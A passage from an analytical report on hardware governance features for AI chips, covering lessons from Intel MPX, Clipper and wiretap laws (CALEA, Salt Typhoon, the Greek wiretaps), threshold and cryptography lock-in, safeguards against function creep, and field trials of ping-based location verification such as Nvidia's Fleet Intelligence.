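Clipper failed partly because people distrusted its purpose, but Intel's Memory Protection Extensions (MPX) failed even though almost nobody opposed its purpose. Attackers often take over a program by making it read or write outside the memory it should be using. MPX let the processor check whether each access stayed within bounds. Intel announced it in 2013 and began shipping it in processors in late 2015.

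In *Intel MPX Explained*, Oleksenko, Kuvaiskii and colleagues (2017) found that MPX, Intel's hardware feature for checking memory bounds, slowed programs by about 50 percent on average. They thought a protection had a chance of adoption only if it slowed programs by at most 10 to 20 percent. The processor had room for just four sets of bounds, so larger programs had to fetch the rest from memory through a slow two-step lookup. Between 3 and 10 percent of the programs tested would not compile or run, and another 8 to 13 percent needed substantial changes to run correctly. Later versions could have fixed the speed and the bugs, but they considered two problems fundamental to the design: errors in programs that do several things at once, and restrictions on how a program arranges its memory.

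MPX also needed changes to the processor, the operating system, the compiler (which turns source code into a runnable program) and often the program itself. GCC, a widely used compiler, dropped MPX in 2019, and Intel listed it as removed the same year. Linux was the only mainstream operating system to support it widely. The Linux developers then removed it too, and according to the note with which project leader Torvalds accepted the change, MPX had never gained wide adoption. Developers were still removing leftover support in March 2024, when a patch to the debugging tool GDB (2024) marked its MPX commands as obsolete.

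Clipper and MPX each took years of work but were easily abandoned because few people relied on them, so neither shows a bad design becoming permanent. Processors without MPX skip its instructions, so Intel could drop it without breaking programs that used it. A feature that two governments use to check a treaty would be much harder to drop, because each would suspect the other of wanting a weaker replacement.

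### What could date a chip feature

Many proposed features support rules about large training runs. But AI developers can increasingly improve a model after training by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times, which is called inference scaling. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that would normally take 10^26 training operations but might need only 10^24 if the model does more work when people use it. The European, American and British rules that Ansari reviews all set thresholds for training and do not address inference. Barnett replies that if dangerous amounts of inference need a large cluster, governments may already be monitoring that cluster. This helps only if the monitoring covers inference as well as training. A counter of all operations would record both, while a feature that detects only training would miss the inference.

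A chip that counts training compute accurately could still fail to detect a dangerous model made by distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. The small model can keep much of the larger one's ability, while its own training may stay far below any compute limit. Detecting it would require a record of where the training data came from, which a simple counter built today would not keep.

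Distributed training could make features that limit how chips connect ineffective. A cap on how fast chips can communicate outside a fixed group works only if training a frontier model requires a big cluster with fast links. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe new algorithms that need much less communication, so developers could spread a training run over several sites. They warn that this makes training harder to detect and shut down, though they think export controls will remain useful.

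#### Thresholds

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. Barnett cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, even at the low end, a model that takes 10,000 H100s to train would take about 1,000 two years later.

If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it falls by a factor of k after

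ln(k) ÷ ln(r) years

If a dangerous ability needs 10^26 operations today and a treaty bans training runs above 10^24, the ratio k is 100. If the operations needed fall by a factor of r each year, developers could train a model with that ability within the limit after about 4.2 years if r is 3, two years if r is 10, and 1.1 years if r is 60. A new chip design could take six years to make up most of the world's chips, so a limit fixed in the circuit might be obsolete before the feature was widespread.

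Regulators may also need to raise a threshold. In the earlier paper on hardware, Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European Union's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, because the computing power used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. A threshold meant to cover only the largest developers has to rise as they grow, while one meant to prevent a particular ability has to fall as algorithms improve. A chip designer can't know which kind governments will choose, so the threshold should not be fixed in the silicon.

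#### Cryptography

The off-switch in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* checks licences with elliptic-curve signatures, a widely used method whose security rests on a mathematical problem that today's computers can't solve in a reasonable time. When the factory makes the chip, it permanently fixes both the circuit that checks signatures and the public key, which is stored in mask ROM. If someone breaks the signature method, nobody can repair those chips.

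The same proposal warns that quantum computers might break commonly used public-key methods. Other weaknesses can emerge with little notice. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in algorithms now in use. They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether elliptic-curve signatures are among them. A company can replace a weak algorithm in its software, but not one hardwired into a chip.

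The damage from a broken signature scheme depends on what the signatures control. If they authorise operating licences, an attacker could forge licences and keep forbidden chips running. If they activate a dormant feature, an attacker could forge the activation order and restrict someone else's data centre. The second failure endangers honest owners, so dormant features have a greater need for cryptography that engineers can replace.

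Petrie's off-switch design partly addresses this risk. A chip could carry several kinds of security block, some using algorithms that resist quantum computers, some using a shared secret key, and some using no cryptography. Blocks of the last kind would hold 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly licence would have to contain 50 of them, chosen at random. After five years the licences could have revealed half the bits, so an attacker would have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits in a licence, which would take roughly a year at one guess per second. Because the chip needs all the blocks to function, breaking one kind would not unlock it. However, an attacker could extract the secrets from blocks that hold secret keys or secret bits, a weakness the elliptic-curve version avoids. A fault in any of the designs could also stop a chip that its owner is using legally.

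### Keeping the design changeable

The most ambitious remedy is to make the rules programmable. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* argues that researchers can't foresee every use, so they should value flexible tools that governments may or may not use. For example, governments could change what the sealed FlexHEG enclosure measures by updating its firmware. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working.

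An update requirement like that solves one problem but lets whoever signs the updates halt every chip by refusing to sign. It therefore works as an operating licence, even if governments wanted only to measure how chips were used. Petrie and colleagues also expect that adapting the verification methods to new kinds of AI may be slow and expensive, though AI programming tools could reduce the cost.

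Programmability also makes the feature easier to repurpose. With new firmware, the processor that checks the total computation used in training could confine chips to one country or require permission for every large job. Petrie and colleagues would require several governments to sign each change and would designate some workloads that the chips must always allow. These protections work only if they are hard to change, so designers have to fix the limits on the regulator's power while leaving the technical measurements adjustable. But those limits may also turn out to be wrong for the AI of 2035.

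Replaceable cryptography involves a similar tradeoff. Engineers could keep the signature check in firmware or leave blank memory for a new public key. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* avoids writable key storage because someone could set the wrong key, by accident or on purpose. A chip also has to check a signature before it accepts a replacement key, and attackers who have broken the old signature method can sign a key of their own. The chip therefore needs a second, unrelated method from the start and should accept a new key only when both signatures are valid.

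Lawmakers can avoid fixing a design by specifying only the required result. A law could require an exporter to detect within a week that a chip has left its approved country, and let the company decide how. The Chip Security Act's March 2026 text is close to this. But companies may then comply without building anything into their chips, or choose incompatible methods that a treaty verifier can't use. Thresholds also need a revision procedure. The EU's AI Act allows updates to its threshold but, as Ansari notes, gives no automatic formula for making them.

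Engineers can also publish working prototypes before anyone writes a standard. Blaze found the Clipper flaw with a sample card and the chip's ordinary interface, without seeing the classified design, so a public trial before approval would probably have exposed it. Prototypes must be realistic, however. Developers could try MPX on an emulator before Intel sold any chips with it, but an emulator can't show how fast the real circuit will be. The first comprehensive independent tests came more than a year after the launch. Publishing a design also helps attackers, but this matters less for treaty features because rival governments would insist on seeing the design anyway.

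### A poor early design or none

Whether to wait until engineers know more, as Collingridge's dilemma might suggest, depends mostly on whether a poor design would delay a better one. Suppose engineers could have a crude feature ready in three years, or skip it and have a good one ready in five. If the crude feature didn't delay the good one, building it would improve the chance of having a working feature when it is needed, even if the crude one rarely worked. Otherwise, the crude feature would have to work often enough to make up for the delay.

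The table shows the minimum chance of working that the crude feature must have to be worth building first. It assumes, as in the earlier readiness calculations, that the need is equally likely to arise in any month, and that the good feature always works.

| Delay to the good feature | Need five years away on average | Need two years away on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 27% | 19% |
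| 2 years | 40% | 27% |

People who expect the need soon should therefore accept a worse first design. Even with the longer average, a crude feature with a 50% chance of working is better than nothing if it delays its successor by no more than two years. Barnett's grading of setbacks also favours acting. Barnett thinks governments could recover from subverted chip monitoring by using more intrusive inspection, but would find it difficult to regain track of chips that have already spread and almost impossible to undo algorithmic progress.

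The table leaves out the harm a poor design can do while it is in use. A flawed location check mostly wastes money and misses some smugglers, and its makers can correct it with a firmware update. A flawed hardwired off-switch could stop thousands of chips from doing lawful work, and nobody could repair them, so it needs to meet a much higher standard before it ships.

A poor design can also be worse than none if governments trust it too much. Fake Clipper packets passed every check the receiving phone could make, so the police would have learned that a packet was useless only when they tried to decrypt the call. A government that dismissed its inspectors because every chip reported compliance could likewise miss a secret training run. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to have flaws, and would rely on them only alongside inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and ordinary espionage.

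## Use of the features beyond their first purpose

A chip feature that works as designed can still do harm if someone uses it for another purpose. In an authorised extension, the government or company that controls the feature widens its use beyond the purpose lawmakers approved, which critics call function creep. In a takeover, an outsider such as a foreign spy agency seizes control of the feature. The distinction matters when designers choose protections, because a safeguard against outsiders may do nothing to stop a government that controls the feature.

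### How a use widens

Cost is one reason features get used beyond their first purpose. Suppose a feature costs $5 billion to build, and a new use of it, such as enforcing a tax rule, is worth only $100 million to the government. Nobody would build the feature for that use alone. But once every chip has it, the new use might cost $10 million in staff and software, and officials would have good reason to go ahead. Some new uses would be welcome, such as finding stolen chips, so only the harmful ones belong in H, the expected harm in the build-now rule.

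The first use also makes the next one easier to defend. Once a court has accepted one use, supporters of another only have to argue that it is similar. A use that affects few people will also meet little opposition. Export rules are an extreme case, because the owners they restrict mostly live abroad and can't vote against the lawmakers responsible.

### The American wiretap law

Police could once tap a call by clipping a wire to the customer's line, but digital exchanges and mobile phones made this difficult. In 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which required phone companies to build the ability to tap calls into their networks. Police still needed a court order (Congressional Research Service, *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*). The law exempted "information services". According to *CALEA Was a National Security Disaster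 Waiting to Happen* (Landau, 2024), the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, had assured Congress that the law would not apply to the internet.

The earliest additions came through a technical standard that a trade association of equipment makers adopted in 1997. It would show police which cell tower was nearest to a mobile phone at the start and end of each call. Privacy groups protested that this went beyond the law, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, adopted the standard in 1999. The FCC also granted six of eleven further capabilities the FBI had requested. A court struck down four of the six in 2000, but the FCC reinstated them in 2002.

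In March 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to extend CALEA to internet services. The law let the FCC do this for any service that replaced a substantial portion of local telephone service, if the extension was in the public interest. In August 2005 the FCC ruled that broadband access and internet calls connected to the phone network qualified. Providers had until May 2007 to comply, largely at their own expense.

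Universities, libraries, civil-liberties groups and the computer maker Sun Microsystems challenged the ruling and lost two to one. In *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission*, Judge Sentelle (2006) wrote for the majority that the FCC had made a reasonable choice under the replacement clause. According to CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal*, the dissenting judge said that the FCC "apparently forgot to read the words of the statute". Senator Patrick Leahy, CALEA's main sponsor, said the decision went against what Congress had intended.

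There was a serious reason for the extension, since criminals could otherwise have escaped wiretaps by switching to internet calls. But it came only eleven years after the law passed. The written exemption and Freeh's assurance didn't prevent it, because the same law let the regulator widen its scope. The opponents were also well organised, so the small size of the affected group can't fully explain the extension.

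### Salt Typhoon

In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers tied to the Chinese government had broken into American telecom networks, in a campaign known as Salt Typhoon. The next month the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2024), confirmed that the intruders had stolen customers' call records and copied information that police had requested under court orders.

Landau argues that CALEA almost certainly made the breach possible. The law led phone companies to automate wiretaps and store the orders centrally, and a foreign government can learn from a list of targets which of its spies the FBI has found. But a senior FBI official said in December 2024 that the hackers had entered around 80 providers in the United States and abroad, and that the wiretap systems were one of several targets and not always the way in (Nextgov, *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much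 broader’ aims, officials say*, 2024). At two companies, the hackers explored other parts of the network before moving to the wiretap system. So CALEA gave intruders something worth stealing, but the public evidence doesn't show that the networks would have been safe without it.

The evidence is clearer that officials neglected the security of the wiretap functions they had ordered. Landau met FCC staff in 2011 and found that they had never considered requiring security tests of them. When manufacturers submitted their switches to the National Security Agency for defence use, the agency found problems in every one it tested.

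Carriers' duty to protect these systems is still weaker than their duty to build them. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA obliges carriers to secure their networks, but that November it withdrew the ruling as unlawful (FCC, 2025). A Senate bill from September 2026 would have government and industry write voluntary best practices (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*).

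Keeping such systems in government hands may not help much. Early in 2026, someone breached the network the FBI uses to manage wiretaps, and the intrusion counted as a "major incident" under federal law (Bloomberg Government, *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’*, 2026).

### The Greek wiretaps

Intruders in Greece used a wiretap function that the phone company had never switched on. Ericsson's phone exchanges could include two parts for lawful wiretaps, one that copied the calls and a management system in which staff entered each warrant. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs the case from parliamentary testimony and technical documents. Vodafone Greece had not bought the wiretap option, but a software upgrade in early 2003 installed the copying part anyway. Activating the function properly would have cost Vodafone millions of dollars,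 according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Schneier's *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (2006).

In August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed hidden software that used the copying part to send duplicates of calls to phones they controlled. They tapped about 100 phones, including those of the prime minister, several ministers and an employee of the US embassy. Where both parts are present, an engineer can compare the active taps with the warrants on file. Vodafone had no warrant file, and an audit might have failed even with one, because the intruders had hidden the taps from the exchange's own listings.

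Vodafone found the intrusion by luck, when an update to the hidden software in January 2005 stopped some text messages from arriving and the company asked Ericsson to investigate. By then the taps had run for more than five months. Vodafone later destroyed visitor records and wiped access logs that might have identified the culprits, who were still unknown when Prevelakis and Spinellis published their account in 2007. A Greek regulator fined the company €76 million.

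A chipmaker could repeat this mistake by shipping a dormant feature and adding the monitoring only when the feature is activated. The records of activation orders and the signed reports that the feature is off should work from the day the chip ships, because nobody checks a feature they expect to be off.

### Extensions in AI chips

Governance features differ in how much work an extension would take.

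| Feature and first purpose | Possible extension | What the extension needs |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks to find smuggled chips | Slowing chips that leave an approved country | A new rule and new firmware |
| Operating licences to stop smuggled chips | Refusing renewals to a country in a trade dispute | A decision by whoever signs the licences |
| Metering to enforce a limit on frontier training | Monitoring much smaller developers | A lower threshold |
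| Programmable rules to verify a treaty | Any restriction that the firmware can enforce | A signed update |

Location checks are the safest of these features because they cannot control the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also points to the Chip Security Act's clause on kill switches and geofences, which disable a chip outside an approved area. But that clause provides only that the Act "may not be construed as requiring" them, so another law still could. It is no more explicit than CALEA's exemption for information services was.

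The second row describes trade pressure. The US government has already used export controls on AI chips for purposes other than security. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. If chips needed operating licences, a government could also make demands of customers who had bought them years earlier. Buyers of other American technology already worry about this kind of dependence. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter jet, and CSIS lists American control through embedded software among the reasons, along with cost and a wish for autonomy.

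Use of the features could spread from frontier developers to ordinary users for good reasons. As better algorithms reduce the computing power that a dangerous ability needs, a limit meant to cover that ability has to fall too. Within a few years, the limit could apply to many more companies and perhaps to universities. The draft bill that CSIS describes excludes consumer hardware, but that exclusion becomes harder to keep as the limit falls.

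Extension is not inevitable. CALEA and the Greek case are well known because they went badly, but Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining never grew into a wider restriction. The company removed it after 20 months, when it no longer served a purpose.

### What location data reveals

Supporters argue that location checks reveal less than data-centre operators already collect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that operators record the power use and temperature of each chip, and that power patterns could reveal when a company trains its models. A timed check would show only that a chip is within about 50 miles of some point. Ansari's survey of monitoring methods supports the comparison with evidence that cloud providers already record the type of chip each customer uses, the hours of use, the network layout and the bandwidth, mainly for billing and fraud detection.

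The argument is right about the information from any one chip. But Ansari also notes that each provider's records cover only its own chips. A register of all exported chips would combine locations that nobody now holds together, and Hoefer warns that such a system could expose sensitive sites and become a target. That fear is reasonable after Salt Typhoon. A list of chips under suspicion would be especially valuable to smugglers, because they could see from it which of their shell companies investigators had found.

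The Action Fund replies that companies would hold the data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This limits routine surveillance, but hackers could still break into the companies, as Salt Typhoon did with phone companies. CSIS reads the original bill as letting the Commerce Department monitor how chips are used after export and collect data from exporters. Companies could reduce the risks of both surveillance and hacking by deleting the result whenever a chip passes its check.

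### Which safeguards would bind a government

Safeguards that exist only in law are the weakest against a determined government, which can often change or reinterpret the law. Several other safeguards would work partly or wholly through the hardware.

The strongest safeguard is a function too narrow to extend. If the location circuit has no connection to the circuits that do the chip's work, no court ruling can turn it into an off-switch. A government could still order the chipmaker to write firmware that slows the chip, much as Nvidia's software slowed cryptocurrency mining, but it could do that even if the chip had no governance features. Owners can refuse the update as long as the chip doesn't need updates to keep working. If they refuse, the government would have to order a new design, which takes about three years to reach the market. The drawback of a narrow feature is that it may turn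 out to measure the wrong thing and can't be adapted.

Splitting the keys restrains a government only if it needs a signature from someone it can't command. Clipper's keys were split between two agencies of the same government, which could stop a thief or a corrupt official but probably not a president. A key holder in another country could refuse. The keys that sign firmware must also be split, or the chipmaker's home government could order an update that removes the need for the other signatures. Against outsiders, split keys work well if each holder stores its share offline and a person has to approve every use. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Blaze, who found the flaw in Clipper, told a House committee that wiretaps once needed a person's approval and no longer do.

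An expiry date in law forces lawmakers to vote again, but they often vote to continue. The Patriot Act set expiry dates for 16 of its surveillance provisions, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. An expiry date in hardware would be much harder to extend. A chip could count its working hours and blow a fuse after, say, five years of use, which would permanently disable the feature on that chip. Because most AI chips last three to six years, a treaty would lose little coverage. But smugglers would know how long they had to wait, and the government could leave the fuse out of the next generation of chips.

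Designers could prevent governments from secretly putting the features to new uses by making the chip reject any order that lacks proof of publication in a public log. Some web browsers already apply a similar rule to the certificates that identify websites. Each log entry could give the order's legal basis and the number of chips affected without naming their owners, so that investigators could still pursue smugglers. A government could openly extend the uses anyway, but foreign buyers and courts would find out at once.

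Independent audits matter most as a protection against takeover. In Greece nobody was comparing the wiretaps with warrants, and in the United States the regulator didn't ask for security tests. But an audit achieves little if nobody has to act on it. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the US government was warned about "perilous" weaknesses in telecom networks about two years before Salt Typhoon became public. An audit could bind a government if the feature turned off unless auditors the government can't dismiss, such as foreign ones, renewed their approval each year. This would give the auditors a veto, so governments would have to trust them almost as much as they trust the key holders.

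### Controls improvised in a crisis

Supporters of early building reply that a government facing an AI emergency without suitable tools will still act. It may shut off large numbers of chips, as Barnett and colleagues warn, or seize them or search private computers, and it will write the rules in weeks with little scrutiny. Engineers and lawmakers who prepare earlier have time to include the safeguards.

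The reply holds only if governments would use the prepared tool instead of cruder ones, and American surveillance after September 2001 is a reason to doubt that they would. Congress had created a special court in 1978 to approve wiretaps in national-security cases, and phone companies already had the equipment because of CALEA. In October 2001 President George W. Bush nevertheless secretly authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international calls and emails without that court's approval.

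Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a crisis in which improvised controls would do $500 billion more harm than prepared ones. If governments would use the prepared controls instead of improvised ones half the time, preparing them saves $50 billion on average. That is more than the $30 billion expected harm from a 3 percent chance of a $1 trillion abuse. If governments would make that switch only one time in five, the saving falls to $20 billion, which is less than the expected harm from abuse. The $500 billion should exclude any benefit already credited to the feature for shortening a crude pause, so that the same benefit isn't counted twice.

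A tool built in advance can also be misused in years without a crisis, when an improvised one would not yet exist. The reply is therefore strongest for features that are useful only in an emergency and whose limits are built into the hardware. It is much weaker for an operating licence that a single government can refuse to renew when there is no emergency.

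## What early field trials can teach

Engineers can calculate some properties of a governance feature in advance, such as how much of the chip it takes up, but they need field trials to learn how often it will cast suspicion on an honest owner, how much work it will make for a data centre's staff, and whether customers will switch suppliers to avoid it. If an operator in Malaysia sends a faulty server to a repair depot in Taiwan, a location check would find that the chip stops responding and then responds again from another country, much as a smuggled chip might. The operator may also fit a spare, and someone then has to retire the old chip's key in the register and enter the new one. Engineers can learn how often people get such steps wrong only in working data centres.

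Location verification is the natural feature to try first, because a check needs no new hardware and can't stop a chip.

### How a ping becomes a distance

In a timed check, the trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number to sign with its own key, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so

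maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Over fibre, a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the landmark. CNAS gave 1,500 km because it used the speed of light in a vacuum. The fibre figure is more useful in practice, but an owner with a chain of radio relays could place the chip farther away and still answer in time, since signals cross air almost as fast as a vacuum. Singapore is about 2,600 km from Hong Kong, so a chip in Hong Kong would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a Singapore landmark over fibre, while a chip in southern Malaysia could answer in a few milliseconds.

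Each millisecond of added delay makes a chip look 100 km farther away, whether the delay comes from an indirect cable route, a busy router or the signing itself. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that a deliberately slowed chip could seem to be almost anywhere on Earth, which is suspicious in itself. Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them, and fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide.

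Regulators could get tighter location estimates by assuming the slower speeds that real networks achieve. But if they assume too slow a speed, the estimated distances come out too short, and there may be no location that fits them all. Engineers who tried this saw no such errors in experiments, but on the real internet they couldn't locate some machines.

The tests so far are small. Avellar describes the prototype on Nvidia's H100 as rudimentary, so it shows that existing chips can take part in a timed check but gives little idea of the error rate. In a test on a newer Nvidia B200 server, 169 public internet probes placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. That is close to the best accuracy CSET expects, about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This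 accuracy is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not to reliably separate neighbouring data centres.

Checking many machines is also slow. Researchers who located VPN companies' servers by timing needed a full day for each of the larger companies, and pinging a machine from every landmark at once can overwhelm it. Avellar suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, could periodically ask exporters or owners to start an exchange with the nearest landmark. This avoids overloading the machines but adds a task for the operator's staff.

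### When a chip doesn't answer

A smuggler's easiest response to a check is to disconnect the chip from the internet, so regulators will mostly be looking at missing replies. Legally held chips also miss checks, because they break, sit in storage or run in data centres that block outside connections.

Suppose exporters have sold 5 million chips abroad and smugglers have diverted 1 percent of them, none of which respond to checks. If 2 percent of the legitimate chips also miss a given check, about a third of the unresponsive chips are smuggled, and investigators have a useful list. If 10 percent of the legitimate chips miss it, only about one in eleven is smuggled, and investigators have more than half a million chips to look into. The timing method is the same in both cases. A trial in a few dozen ordinary data centres would give a much better idea of which rate is more realistic.

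### Comparing methods on paper

CSET's researchers assessed five kinds of methods for locating a chip without running a trial: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning and pings. They judged whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. One of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only physical inspections and pings currently meet all four criteria. The other methods fall short on security, and some also fall short on accuracy or verifiability.

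The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of the two methods that passed. Inspections found no more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. That is strong evidence about how the two methods rank, but a simulation can vary only the quantities its designers thought to include, and someone still has to measure their real values. Feldgoise said that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

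CSET recommends a testing period in which companies choose their own method, after which BIS could mandate the best one or leave the choice open. The first stage of the Chip Security Act could serve as this period, since it lets the Commerce Department accept several methods. CSET also wants a certified third party to run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest. Outside operation could make the evidence more complete too, because a chipmaker that tests its own system has little reason to publish its failures.

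### Nvidia's software

The largest deployment so far is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia announced it as an optional service in December 2025 and stressed that its chips contain no tracking hardware or kill switches. A small program on each server sends data on power use, temperature and faults to a service Nvidia runs. The program can read the machine's state but not change it, and Nvidia has published the code so that customers can check this. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reports that the program estimates location from the time the server takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers.

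In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that ping-based tracking was two to four years away. Nvidia had its version in customers' data centres less than 18 months later, but that version is easier to build because it relies on the owner to install it.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs by 30 November 2026. That is about 0.5 percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide, though their count includes other makers' chips. The software is free and helps operators find failing hardware. The chief scientific officer of Lambda, a cloud company that tried it early, praised it for this. Low uptake despite these advantages is discouraging, although the product is young and operators may already have monitoring tools they like.

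Nvidia's plan to make the software compulsory for specialised cloud companies outside the United States could be a much better trial than the voluntary stage, because it will include owners who would rather not take part. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, expects the new compliance measures to matter most for Nvidia's partners in places such as Malaysia and Singapore. If customers there accept the requirement, there will be less reason to fear that location checks will drive buyers to Chinese suppliers. But Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said when the rule starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses.

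The software is also weakest where smuggling is most likely. A smuggler who has bought chips through a reseller can leave it off. Nvidia supports signed proof of a chip's identity only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so an H100 can send health reports through Fleet Intelligence, but the software can't verify that the reports came from that chip. H100s can already sign such reports when they run in confidential-computing mode, so the limit isn't in the hardware. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) tested this on Google's cloud and found that the core functions worked as expected.

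### Bringing in attackers

Cooperative trials like these can reveal honest mistakes, but they show little about what happens when the owner wants the check to fail. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on commercial attestation systems, and *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) treats it as a real possibility that someone with physical access could extract an AI chip's key. Petrie and colleagues therefore expect location checks to be much more trustworthy on chips that better protect their keys from physical attack.

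The closest thing to a hostile trial is a testbed run by the startup Lucid Computing. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster, where a government-funded red team tries to defeat verification mechanisms. The red team has technical authority over the test plan and publishes its results, including negative ones. This is a better design than a chipmaker's own trial because the people a failure would embarrass can't steer the tests away from it or hide it.

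These trials are small, however. Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* offers researchers free use of a site in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing what they find. The site has one cabinet installed and room for more, but GPU hardware is not guaranteed. This may not be the site that Amodo describes, but both are tiny compared with the millions of chips in service. If a red team fails to break a system, that shows only that this team could not break it with the time and money it had, and a government that owned the chips might have far more of both.

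Even for honest failures, size matters. If a trial of n chips produces no false alarms, the true rate f could still be as high as the value that leaves a 5 percent chance of seeing none:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a trial of 1,000 chips produces no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, or 15,000 false alarms each time a regulator checks 5 million chips. A trial of 100,000 chips with no false alarms would reduce that to at most 150. These figures assume that chips fail independently, but chips in one data centre share a network, a firmware version and the same staff. If the 100,000 chips sat in 20 data centres, the trial would provide only about 20 observations of any fault that affects a whole site. Even if no site had such a fault during the trial, the true rate could still be up to about 14 percent of sites. Regulators would learn more from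 many small trials in different countries than from one large one.

Some failures will not show up in any trial. Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining failed when the company accidentally published software that removed it, an error that no test of the card would have predicted.

Trials with a rival government are possible too. Amodo cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The two governments had disagreed for years about how accurately they could measure the size of each other's tests, and a 1974 treaty limiting that size had still not come into force. It came into force in 1990. Better relations at the end of the Cold War surely helped, but the experiment gave both sides measurements they had made themselves.

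### From export control to a treaty

Export control gives governments a reason to run location checks now, and the experience would carry over to only some parts of a treaty.

| Part a treaty might need | What export control would test |
|---|---|
| Chip identities and a register | Most of it, including repairs, resales and lost keys |
| Landmark servers | Accuracy and upkeep, but under American control |
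| Inspections after an alert | Staffing and procedure, but only outside the United States |
| Protection against tampering | Resistance to smugglers, but not to a government that owns the data centre |
| Keys shared between governments | Nothing, because the chipmaker can hold them all |
| Checks on what a chip computes | Nothing |

Remote access is the biggest gap. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. A chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents remotely passes every location check. Companies can comply with the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access by checking their customers' identities, without any feature that examines the work itself.

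Work on checking computation is at a much earlier stage. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Network taps copy the traffic on the cables, and a verifier reruns some of the work to see whether the results match. Amodo's account includes no results yet. Trials matter because identical AI chips can produce slightly different answers to the same job, so engineers have to find a tolerance that accepts these differences but still catches cheating.

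*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording all traffic into and out of a cluster for a verification facility to check. A gateway device would remove signals hidden in the timing of messages, and neither side would have to trust the other's processors. Nobody has built the device, although a demonstration version should cost only about as much as employing a small team. The design in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* also exists only on paper, and its author hopes critics will find its flaws before anyone tests it in a laboratory.

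Export control could steer engineers away from the design a treaty would need. American officials have strong reasons to prefer a central record of where each chip is, which a rival government would be unlikely to accept. Petrie and colleagues describe an alternative in which the chip times its own messages to the landmarks, possibly without identifying itself, and then signs a statement that it is in an allowed area. A trial could test both versions on the same machines for little extra money. If officials tried only the central version, lock-in would make that design harder to change later.

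### What a trial is worth

A trial pays for itself if

chance that it changes the design × cost of the mistake avoided > cost of the trial

A field trial can improve a design only if the design has a serious flaw, the trial finds it, and engineers can still fix it. Suppose a new off-switch has a 25 percent chance of a serious flaw, an adversarial trial has a 50 percent chance of finding it, and engineers have an 80 percent chance of fixing it in time. The chance of a useful change is then 10 percent. If shipping the flaw would cost $300 million, the trial has an expected value of $30 million.

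A friendly trial with only a 10 percent chance of finding the same flaw would be worth $6 million. An adversarial trial held after the factory has made the masks, when the chance of a timely fix might be 20 percent, would be worth $7.5 million. So a trial can lose most of its value if nobody attacks the feature or if it comes too late. A friendly trial can also do harm if officials take its success as proof that the feature is secure and mandate it for that reason.

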